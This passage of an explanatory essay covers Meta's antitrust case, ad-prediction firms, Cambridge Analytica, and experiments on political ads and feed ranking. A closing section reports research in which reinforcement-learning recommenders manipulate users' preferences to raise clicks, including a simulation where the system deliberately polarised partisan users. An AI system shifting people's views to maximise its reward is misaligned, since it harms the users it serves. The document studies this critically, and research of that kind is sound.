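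Competition lawyers usually define a market by imagining that one company owns every product in it. If that company could profitably raise prices by about 5 per cent for a lasting period, the market is wide enough. If too many customers would leave, the market must also include whatever they would switch to. Facebook and Instagram are free, so the equivalent of a price rise is making the apps slightly worse, for example by adding more advertisements.

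Nobody had run that exact test, so Boasberg relied on occasions when an app became unavailable.

| Event | What people did |
|---|---|
| YouTube went down for 90 minutes, 2018 | Spent 7% more time on Facebook |
| India banned TikTok, 2020 | After nine months, spent over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram |
| Meta's apps went down for several hours, October 2021 | Turned most to TikTok, then YouTube; Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
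| TikTok went offline in the US for about half a day, January 2025 | Spent 58–72% more time on Instagram and 10–12% more on Facebook |

Use in India might have risen without the ban, so John List, an economist who testified for Meta, compared it with a weighted average of other countries where people's earlier use of the apps had matched India's. Across those countries, time on Facebook did not change and time on Instagram rose by about 25 per cent. The ban therefore seems to have roughly doubled Instagram use. But Instagram introduced Reels in India within two weeks of the ban, which may explain some of the increase.

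Boasberg gave most weight to an experiment that List ran with 6,000 people. He paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and their use fell by about two-thirds. List then divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of people's time before the experiment. If an app had 10 per cent of someone's time beforehand and received 27 per cent of the freed time, the ratio would be 2.7. A ratio above 1 suggests that people chose the app as a substitute and weren't just filling time in their usual way.

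| App people turned to | When paid to use Facebook less | When paid to use Instagram less |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's other app | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

In a market that included TikTok and YouTube, Meta had about 30 per cent of the time people spent, far too little for a monopoly under US law. Boasberg thought the case for including YouTube was more debatable, but he held that even Meta's 54 per cent share without YouTube was too low. He described Meta's apps as "primarily recommendation systems hooked onto messaging tools".

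The FTC answered that people who want to see their friends' news still have nowhere else to go. It compared Meta to a town's only supermarket, which would still face no competition for groceries if it began selling pet food and competing with pet shops. Boasberg replied that people had begun leaving Facebook and Instagram for TikTok before Reels existed, so they must have been giving up friends' posts for strangers' videos.

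The FTC also pointed to Meta's profits. Its expert put the company's rate of return at 36 to 41 per cent a year, against a cost of capital of about 10 per cent. Boasberg found that good management, risky investments or Meta's skill at targeting ads could also explain such profits, and that the FTC had not ruled these out. Prediction therefore helped Meta's defence as a possible legitimate source of its high profits, though Boasberg did not estimate how much of the profit came from it.

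The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that supports the FTC's appeal, objects that an outage is like an infinite price rise, and that people may react differently to a small, lasting one. It adds that figures for time spent don't show why people switched. It also argues that if Meta's profits stayed high after TikTok arrived, TikTok can't be much of a constraint. The first objection is fair, and Boasberg accepted that none of the evidence matched the standard test. The argument about profits is weaker, because Meta could have lost viewers to TikTok while earning more from each remaining hour of use through better ads.

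Boasberg read the law as requiring proof that Meta has a monopoly now, so he did not decide whether it had one in 2012 or 2014, or whether buying the two companies was illegal. The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026. Its main argument, according to Koenig's *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (2026), is that the judge should have looked at the market as it stood when the agency sued in 2020. Reels was new then, and TikTok had about half its present American audience. The FTC was still pressing the appeal in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

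### Selling predictions without an audience

TikTok, Meta and YouTube use their predictions on their own audiences. Criteo and AppLovin sell ad prediction but show nearly all their ads on other companies' websites and apps, so they give some idea of what a company can earn from prediction without a large audience of its own.

Criteo, founded in Paris in 2005, became known for retargeting. If someone looks at a pair of shoes in an online shop and leaves, Criteo predicts whether an ad would bring them back and bids for space on the next site they visit. It has agreements with thousands of retailers, whose websites send it data on what shoppers look at and buy, but it doesn't control the browsers that carry this information. When Apple restricted tracking in its Safari browser in 2017, Criteo warned that the change would leave its 2018 revenue, after payments for ad space, about 22 per cent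 below plan.

AppLovin, a Californian company that mostly sells ads inside mobile games, introduced a new version of its prediction model, Axon, in 2023. Its revenue from advertising software rose from about $1.05 billion in 2022 to $3.2 billion in 2024. This is some of the best evidence that a better model can quickly increase a company's revenue, since AppLovin had no popular social app of its own. The model may not explain all of the growth, because 2022 was a poor year for mobile advertising.

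Besides its model, AppLovin owns MAX, software that many game developers use to auction their ad space. MAX gives AppLovin a steady supply of places to show ads and information about what they sell for. AppLovin also bought Adjust, a measurement firm, in 2021 and published its own games until 2025. A competitor with an equally good model would still have to persuade developers to let it bid.

| 2024 | Advertising revenue | Growth over a year |
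|---|---|---|
| Criteo, after paying for ad space | $1.1 billion | 10% |
| AppLovin, after paying for ad space | $3.2 billion | 75% |
| Meta | $161 billion | 22% |

AppLovin was growing more than three times as fast as Meta, but Meta's advertising revenue was still about 50 times as large. Criteo paid roughly $0.8 billion of its $1.9 billion total revenue to the owners of the websites and apps where its ads appeared. Meta shows most of its ads in its own apps, so it makes no such payments for those ads.

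## Effects on votes and political opinions

Political campaigns buy ads through the same systems as shops, and platforms rank political posts in the same feeds as holiday photographs. A campaign might use prediction to find the voters most open to its message, and a platform's ranking might change how much political content people see and from whom. Any campaign with enough money can answer a rival's ads, but only the platform can change the ranking.

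### What Cambridge Analytica could do

Cambridge Analytica, the brand name of the British SCL group of companies, became famous for saying it could sway voters by targeting their personalities. In 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told an audience that the firm had a model to predict the personality of every adult in the United States. After Donald Trump won that year's presidential election, Nix said the firm had played an integral part in the victory.

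Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began investigating in 2017 and went through 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) explained how Cambridge Analytica had worked. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, made a personality quiz app for Facebook. About 300,000 people used it, and it also collected data on their friends, up to 87 million people in all by Facebook's estimate. Kogan used the quiz answers and the users' likes to build a model that predicted personality, then applied it to the friends, who had never taken the quiz. Facebook restricted access to friends' data in April 2014, but Kogan's app kept its access through a grace period.

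Kogan's company sold data on about 30 million American voters to SCL. The two companies used name, date of birth and location to match these people to voter records and to consumer data that SCL had bought. SCL then trained models to score each person on partisanship and other traits, and used the scores to find groups of similar people whom a campaign could target with ads.

SCL claimed in its marketing material to have "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. The datasets the ICO found included voter files with about 50 items on each of 160 million people, consumer data with about 500 items on 160 million, and another consumer file with 3,000 items on 100 million. It also found Facebook likes with 570 items on 30 million people, which left out the great majority of American adults. Someone in all of these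 datasets would have had about 4,100 items, though the ICO's list is incomplete.

SCL mostly used free, well-known machine-learning tools and tried different settings to find what worked best, as any data scientist would. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what the company was telling the public.

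Even a good model would have put many voters in the wrong group. In Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell's contest between software and Facebook friends, the software's personality scores had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own test results. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the share of people whom a model with correlation *r* places on the correct side of the average is

½ + arcsin(*r*) / π

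With *r* at 0.56, the predictions would correctly classify 69 per cent of people as introverts or extraverts, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A campaign that sent one message to introverts and another to extraverts would therefore send the wrong one to nearly a third of its audience.

The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of Kogan's data in 2016, but couldn't tell from the files whether any particular campaign had. It found that the data could not have been used in Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, because the people in it were American voters. The regulator was investigating how the firm handled personal data, so it didn't measure whether the ads changed any votes. The penalties that followed were also for privacy breaches and misleading statements. They include the $25 billion that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay in October 2026, according to *Meta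 on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026).

### Matching ads to personality

*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), by Sandra Matz and colleagues including Kosinski and Stillwell, is the best-known evidence that such targeting can work. Facebook doesn't let advertisers choose people by personality, so the researchers targeted people who liked pages popular with, for example, extraverts or introverts. In three experiments that reached over 3.5 million people, they advertised cosmetics and phone games with messages written for one personality type or its opposite. Ads that matched the audience's personality got up to 40 per cent more clicks and 50 per cent more purchases than ads that didn't.

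Those are relative gains on very small numbers. The cosmetics campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 reached. Buying a lipstick or installing a game is also a much smaller step than changing a vote.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in 2018. The researchers had chosen the audience for each ad, but Facebook's software chose who in that audience saw it, favouring those most likely to respond. Two ads aimed at the same audience could therefore reach different people. Suppose half of the introverts in an audience are keen shoppers, who buy at a rate of 3 in 1,000 after seeing either ad, and the rest buy at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the software shows one ad to an even mix, 2 in 1,000 will buy. If it shows the other to a group that is three-quarters keen shoppers, 2.5 in 1,000 will buy. The second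 ad will appear 25 per cent better even though both are equally persuasive.

Braun and Schwartz (2024) call this problem divergent delivery and show that it affects the tests that ad platforms offer their customers. Because of it, nobody can tell how much of the extra response that Matz and colleagues found came from the wording and how much came from Facebook's own targeting, though this doesn't prove their result wrong.

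Survey experiments avoid the problem because researchers randomly assign who sees which message. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) first tested political ads on a large sample, then used machine learning to predict which ad suited which kind of person. On one issue, showing people the ad predicted to suit them was at least 70 per cent more persuasive on average than the alternatives, which included showing everyone the single best ad. On a second issue, the advantage was much smaller. Using more than one personal characteristic to choose the ad did not increase the advantage, so thousands of data points per person would have added little.

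A 70 per cent gain can still be small in absolute terms. If the best single ad changes 1 mind in 100, a targeted set of ads would change 1.7. Researchers also pay survey participants to look at the ad, whereas people scrolling through a feed can ignore it.

More recent studies have used language models to write the messages, and their results depend on what the targeted messages are compared with. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) found that people rated political ads as more persuasive when the style matched their personality. In a simulation based on those ratings, going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match persuaded an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings didn't remove this advantage. But *Evaluating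 the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) compared targeted messages written by GPT-4 with the best untargeted message and found no advantage. That comparison is more useful to a campaign, because without targeting it would send everyone its best message, not a mismatched one.

### Political ads in real elections

Unlike surveys, field experiments can show whether ads still matter in the middle of an election, when people see thousands of other messages. But critics complained that the early experiments tested too few ads. One pollster compared this to feeding somebody a single potato chip and checking for effects on their health.

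*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested much heavier advertising. Acronym, a left-leaning American non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months in 2020 on social media ads against Trump and for Joe Biden. It targeted voters in five closely fought states who paid little attention to politics and whom a model rated as persuadable. Acronym withheld the ads from a randomly chosen control group, while the other voters saw an average of 754 ads each. Researchers then checked who had voted.

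On average the ads changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people the model had rated as leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. Neither figure is very precise, but the 0.7-point difference between the groups is statistically significant. The effect was strongest on early voting, although that test was not planned in advance.

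The study had about 523,000 people leaning towards Biden and 513,000 leaning towards Trump. By a rough calculation, targeting all of them would have led about 2,100 more Biden leaners and 1,500 fewer Trump leaners to vote. Their preferences were weak, however. If each person had a 65 per cent chance of preferring the candidate they leaned towards and a 35 per cent chance of preferring the other, each extra Biden leaner who voted, and each Trump leaner who stayed at home, would add only 0.3 of a vote to Biden's lead. The total would be about 1,100 votes across five states. Biden won Arizona, the closest of them, by 10,457 votes.

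*Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* confirms that Acronym spent about $4.46 per targeted voter, so each additional Biden leaner who voted cost about $1,000. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the $150,000 Russia reportedly spent on Facebook ads in 2016 could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to affect the result. But they had no data on how people voted, so their calculation leaves out anyone who would have voted anyway but switched sides because of the ads.

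Other trials on turning out voters have found even smaller effects. *Null effects of social media ads on voter registration* (Unan and colleagues, 2024) reports three randomised trials in Britain with groups less likely to be registered. The ads reached many people and drew many clicks but didn't increase registration.

### Removing the ads altogether

*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that removed political ads instead of adding them. For six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta replaced every political ad with a non-political one for randomly chosen users. The experiments involved 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Meta helped to run the study but couldn't block its publication.

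Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, hostility towards the other party, trust in the election or opinions of Trump. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week, so they had plenty of exposure. But only 26 per cent of the ads about the presidential race tried to persuade, while 46 per cent asked for donations. Each party showed its ads mainly to its own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had already decided.

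Campaigns did much of the targeting themselves. About 54 per cent of the political ads that Facebook users saw were targeted at lists of people that the advertiser had uploaded, while 20 per cent used "lookalike" audiences, in which Facebook's software finds people similar to those on a list. Facebook's models still helped determine which people on a list saw an ad, but parties often identified their supporters from their own records.

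A result of "no detectable effect" can be compatible with a larger effect than it suggests. Because people mostly saw ads from their own side, the researchers could estimate what each party gained. They estimated that seeing the ads increased a party's lead by 2 votes for every 100 of its supporters, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.2 to 4.2. When both parties advertise, gains like these largely cancel out, so the total effect on an election could be close to zero even though either party would risk losing votes if it stopped advertising.

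The extra ads for a supporter's own party were also cheap, at about $1.39 per person over the six weeks. Under the researchers' broader definition of a presidential ad, $1,000 bought an estimated 14 votes, but the data are consistent with anything from slightly below zero to 30. An earlier study estimated that television ads returned about 6 votes per $1,000. Much like the retailers in Lewis and Rao's experiments, campaigns therefore can't determine whether the ads are worth the money, even with the largest trials.

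*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) suggests a bigger effect for ads that tell people not to vote. For the study, about 13,500 Americans installed software that recorded the ads they saw before the 2016 election. Some ads were from Russia's Internet Research Agency, which posed as a Black American group and urged a boycott. Non-white people in majority-non-white counties in battleground states received the most ads telling them not to vote. Among people who saw such ads, 65.9 per cent voted, compared with 67.8 per cent of otherwise similar people who didn't see them.

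The study is good evidence of whom the advertisers targeted with these ads, but much weaker evidence of the ads' effect on turnout. Advertisers did not show the ads to people at random, and may have picked people who were already less likely to vote. The study adjusted for 35 characteristics, including voting history. But the gap was not statistically significant when it compared people who saw the suppression ads with people who saw only other political ads, or with people who saw no political ads. The estimate of 4.7 million lost votes also seems to apply the gap to the country's entire voting-age population, as if every adult had seen such an ad. The larger differences reported among non-white voters come from much smaller groups, so those estimates are imprecise.

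### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

Ranking affects what people see whenever they open the app, while an ad campaign lasts only a few months. The largest experiment on ranking and politics was part of the same collaboration with Meta. From late September to late December 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) showed a random sample of Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first, while others kept the usual algorithm. More than 20,000 people took part on each app.

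People given the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps, and what they saw there changed a lot. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. Yet after three months, their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party were much the same as those of people who kept the algorithmic feed.

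The experiment's timing led to a dispute, because Meta made emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit misinformation. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) counted 63 such changes and found that the share of misinformation in users' feeds fell by at least 24 per cent while the changes were in place. For part of the experiment, then, the people who kept the algorithmic feed were using a version that showed less misinformation than usual. If Facebook's normal algorithm is worse for people's politics than a chronological feed, the experiment could have missed the difference.

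The comparison is still valid for the algorithm Facebook was running at the time, because the objection doesn't affect the random assignment. But the objection does make the result harder to apply to an ordinary year. Bagchi and colleagues measured what appeared in feeds, not what people believed, so they didn't show that the normal algorithm would have changed anyone's opinions. Guess and colleagues had already warned that their results might differ outside a polarised election campaign.

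Leaving the apps seems to have a larger effect than changing the order of posts. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found that people who deactivated their accounts before the election took less part in politics, mainly online, and that leaving Facebook reduced their knowledge of general news. Net support for Trump was also slightly lower among people who deactivated, though the difference fell short of the standard the researchers had set in advance. Deactivation removes friends, groups and news along with the ranking, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of the predictions.

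### Hostile posts on Twitter and X

Researchers have found clearer effects on X, in some cases without the company's cooperation. In February 2023, when X was still called Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) collected posts from the feeds of about 800 users and asked the users how each post made them feel. Of the political posts the algorithm selected, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent were hostile to the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in a chronological feed. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they didn't prefer those posts to the chronological ones. These were immediate reactions to single posts, so they don't show whether anyone's attitudes changed for long.

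Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour affect people beyond the moment they see them. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that used a language model to find these posts and move them down the feed for some users and up for others. After ten days, seeing fewer of them made people about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about 2 points colder. By the researchers' comparison, American attitudes had taken about three years to change that much.

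This result is compatible with the Facebook experiment's because the two experiments changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues altered the position of one kind of post on X. Switching Facebook users to a chronological feed removed some uncivil posts but added political and untrustworthy ones, and any effects of these changes could have offset each other. The X study shows that ranking can change how people feel about their opponents, even though replacing Facebook's ranking during one period did not.

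### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Most experiments on ranking take the algorithmic feed away from people who already use it. In summer 2023, Gauthier and colleagues also tested the effect of switching it on. X let users choose between a chronological feed and the algorithmic For You feed, and 24 per cent of the participants had been using the chronological one. The researchers paid people to use one of the two, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Nearly 5,000 Americans completed the experiment.

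| Change in percentage points, compared with people who kept their usual feed | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

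All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Turning on the algorithm moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on this index, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. It had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

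To see why, the researchers compared the first 100 posts people would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one. Posts from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent, while posts from news organisations fell from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average. Conservative activists may have gained because their posts attracted more engagement, or X may have favoured them deliberately. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A study of Twitter from before Elon Musk bought it also found that the algorithm favoured right-wing content.

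The most likely reason for the asymmetry is that people keep following the accounts they discover. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. If they had gone back to a chronological feed, it would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who has used the algorithm for years already follows such accounts, so switching it off doesn't remove them. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found so little effect, since they only switched the algorithm off.

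The explanation isn't certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for those differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who avoid the algorithm may also differ in ways nobody measured, such as how strongly they react to unfamiliar posts. The first column of the table is based on only about 1,200 people. The effects seem to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly changing. Most participants reported their own compliance, and about 15 per cent said they hadn't kept to the assigned feed most of the time.

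The experiment's main lesson for the earlier studies is that taking an algorithm away from long-time users can show whether its effects wear off within a few weeks, but not whether it affected those users in the first place.

### What experiments on individuals can miss

Even an experiment that switches an algorithm on compares people who live in the same society. Suppose the ranking affects someone's opinions directly, through their own feed, by an amount *d*. It also affects them indirectly, through everybody else, by an amount *s*. The control group doesn't get the direct effect, but it does get the indirect one. The experiment therefore measures

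(*d* + *s*) − *s* = *d*

If *d* is 0.1 points and *s* is 1 point, the ranking has moved opinion by 1.1 points and the experiment finds 0.1.

The indirect effect could be large because politicians and publishers want attention. If angry posts reach more people, a politician has a reason to write more of them, and some European parties told Facebook that they had done so after it changed its ranking weights in 2018. A newspaper that loses readers to activists may start to write like them. The politician's speech then appears on television, and the newspaper's article reaches people who have never opened the app. Participants in the control group may also have friends whose opinions the algorithm influenced. Comparing the groups does not reveal these effects because they reach both.

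But the same equation gives no reason to think that *s* is large, or even that it has the same sign as *d*. A party that gains from the ranking may provoke its opponents into organising better, and voters may tire of a style that every politician has copied. The experiment would produce the same *d* in each case. To estimate *s*, researchers would need to vary the ranking across whole regions or countries and compare them. Companies regularly change it for everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group.

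Ranking may have made people more hostile to opposing parties in some places, but long-term trends show that it can't be the main cause of that hostility everywhere. In the study that removed political ads, Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that Americans' hostility to the other party has risen by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. That rise began long before Facebook introduced its news feed in 2006. In a 2022 comparison of twelve rich countries, Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that this kind of hostility had fallen over four decades in several of them, including Germany and Sweden, where people also use social media heavily.

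### How small a shift could decide an election

A small effect can matter a great deal when an election is close. If a voter switches from one candidate to the other, the lead changes by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. To overturn a lead of *m* percentage points by reaching a share *r* of the voters, a campaign or platform has to change the choice of

*m* / (2*r*) per cent of the people it reaches

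In 2016 Hillary Clinton needed to win Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Michigan to become president. She lost all three by less than a percentage point, with the widest margin, 0.77 points, in Wisconsin. The last column of the table below shows roughly how many people a trial would need to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect large enough to change the result, if researchers could see how everyone voted.

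| Share of Wisconsin's voters reached | Share of those reached who would have to switch | People needed in each group of a trial |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.39% | 260,000 |
| Half | 0.77% | 66,000 |
| A quarter | 1.54% | 17,000 |

Changing the minds of 4 voters in 1,000 would therefore have been enough, and few experiments could detect such a small effect. The upper end of Allcott and colleagues' estimate for political ads, 4.2 votes per 100 supporters, equals about 2 people in 100 switching, which is more than any row of the table requires. Their experiment can't rule out that one party's ads would have decided Wisconsin if the other party had bought none. Parties can answer each other's ads, but they can't answer a change in the ranking in the same way. A platform that favoured one side could decide an election this close with an effect so small that outsiders would struggle to prove it.

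In an election that close, many other things could also have changed the result, such as a candidate's travel schedule or the weather on polling day. Nobody could be sure in advance that Wisconsin would be decided by less than a point. If the margin were 5 points and a quarter of the voters were reached, 1 in 10 of those reached would have to switch candidates to change the result, and none of the randomised experiments found an effect on votes close to that size.

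## Whether the software pursues ends of its own

A ranking system can shift opinions because its owners want it to, or as a side effect of showing people popular posts. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a third way in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that software whose reward is clicks can learn to change people, because some people are easier to predict than others. Showing users what they already like gets clicks, but Russell thinks it works better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the software would push users towards extremes. Russell wrote as if this were already happening and counted the resurgence of fascism among the results.

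The Effective Altruism Forum thread *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes the passage and asks what evidence supports it. The original poster accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but suspects that with present algorithms, noise and the larger gain from showing people what they will click today would swamp any gain from changing them.

If Russell is right, some feeds already influence their users over long periods. Those feeds would then fit badly into Barak and Edelman's category of short-term systems, which the two expect to hold most of AI's power.

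### When changing the user pays

Suppose a system makes two recommendations to the same person. Item X earns 0.5 clicks on average and does not change the person's tastes. Item Y earns 0.4, but it changes those tastes so that the next recommendation earns 0.8 instead of 0.5.

| First item | Clicks now | Clicks at the next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

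A myopic model, which scores each item by its immediate click, picks X. A reinforcement learner that maximises the total picks Y. Such learners usually multiply each later reward by a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, so X is worth 0.5 + 0.5*γ* and Y is worth 0.4 + 0.8*γ*, and the learner picks Y whenever *γ* is above one third.

Russell's passage describes algorithms that maximise click-through but omits a necessary condition, which is that the reward has to extend beyond the present click. Predictability also helps only if the person predictably clicks, since someone who ignores everything is very easy to predict but earns the platform nothing.

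Y could be harmless, such as a first guitar lesson that leads someone to watch many more. A myopic model can also change people. If Y got 0.6 clicks now, the myopic model would choose it too, and the person's tastes would change just as much.

Staff can also account for later effects in a score based only on predictions of immediate actions. X's formula, for example, gives weight to a predicted follow, and a follow affects what the reader sees for months. If item Y's later clicks came from a follow, that weight could rank item Y first.

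### Experiments with simulated users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that the way engineers select models can also reward long-term effects. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it were absent. In one test, a program repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A program that learns only from its current reward should defect, and programs trained with ordinary learning methods nearly always did.

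The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each still learned only from its current reward. The selection step favoured programs that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

Krueger and his co-authors also simulated a news site where seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers returned more often if the top articles suited them. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but changed readers' interests more and altered the mix of readers faster. A recommender can become more accurate by driving away people it predicts badly, without changing anyone's mind. The researchers had built these shifts into the simulation, so the result shows only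 that this kind of training can enlarge them. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that they couldn't benefit from their own earlier actions, largely solved the problem in the game but didn't work well on the news site.

Platforms select models in a somewhat similar way when they test two versions of a ranking for a month and keep the one with more engagement. If one version happened to show more items like Y, it could win even though neither version was optimized for anything beyond the next click and nobody intended to change users' tastes. But the effect would have to outweigh all the other differences between the versions.

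*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared myopic and long-term systems using simulated users, who gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected the system to offer. The researchers measured engagement, then valued the same choices by users' initial tastes and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

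| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning got 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic system, but what users ended up choosing had about zero value when judged by their original tastes. The myopic system shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. The penalty kept tastes much closer to where they would otherwise have been, but engagement was 30 per cent lower than reinforcement learning had achieved.

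The researchers deliberately gave the software an incentive to change people. They did this by making users with certain tastes choose less randomly. The paper, which Russell wrote with three co-authors, acknowledges that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice, a much more cautious position than the one in his book.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a precise test for what Russell has in mind. The test compares the real system with the same system trained in a world where recommendations have no effect on people's later preferences. If the two would make different recommendations, the real system is exploiting its influence over users, which the paper calls user tampering. Such a system changes the user's preferences and leaves the rule that rewards it for clicks unchanged.

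In one simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, drawn from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a maximum chance of 75 per cent. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking a right-wing one. Showing that user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one therefore reduces expected clicks by 0.3 immediately but can lead to more clicks later.

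The software learned to use roughly the first quarter of the sequence to find out which side the user was on. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter and left-wing articles for the rest. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It did not use this pattern on the centrist user, whom no article could polarise.

A much cruder program earned similar rewards by recommending articles at random for the first ten and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the learner kept arriving at the harmful strategy when a safer one was available. The similar rewards also suggest that deliberate polarisation added little, so a platform might not lose much by preventing it. However, preventing it is hard, because a system that sticks to a record of someone's original tastes will serve that person badly if they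 develop a new interest on their own.

### Long-term rewards in deployed systems

YouTube has used reinforcement learning on real viewers. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe a model that credits each recommended video with the rewards that follow it:

*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the immediate reward, based on activity such as watching, and a video that nobody clicks gets zero. The model is trained with a method called REINFORCE, which makes videos with high total rewards more likely to appear in similar circumstances. It adds up rewards over only 4 to 10 hours, so it can learn that a video tends to start a long evening of viewing, but not that the video will make someone a devoted follower of a political channel months later. Small changes that each increase the reward within hours could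 still add up over months.

The model also learns almost entirely from records of what earlier recommenders showed people. To correct for this, training gives more weight to records of videos that the new model would show more often than the earlier ones did. If it would show a video three times as often, the record counts three times as much, up to a cap. YouTube's engineers had no realistic simulation of viewers in which the model could discover strange strategies, as a chess program can by playing millions of games against itself. The model could learn a strategy for changing people only if the records already contained evidence of it.

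This model was also only one of many sources of candidate videos, and a separate model ranked the results. In live tests, adapting the correction to a whole page of recommendations increased viewing time by 0.85 per cent. But both versions in each test used the same reward, so the tests didn't measure the effect of the longer horizon.

Later work has extended the approach. Carroll and colleagues cite projects at YouTube, Meta and elsewhere in which reinforcement learning improved performance in live use. Facebook has tried using it to decide when to send notifications, though a participant in the forum thread points out that a myopic method might have done as well. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on YouTube's method and trains a retrieval model on rewards across a session. Meta's LIGE-GR also looks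 ahead, but only within a single list of videos.

### Whether recommendations move real users

Early claims that YouTube radicalised people rested on weak evidence. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on problematic content in YouTube's recommendations, found that most studies had ignored personalisation. Many started from a chosen video and followed links at random, which shows where the links lead but not what a particular viewer would see or choose.

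In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) had four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three followed recommendations, one choosing the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage. The researchers repeated this for 125 histories, most from people who had watched far-right news.

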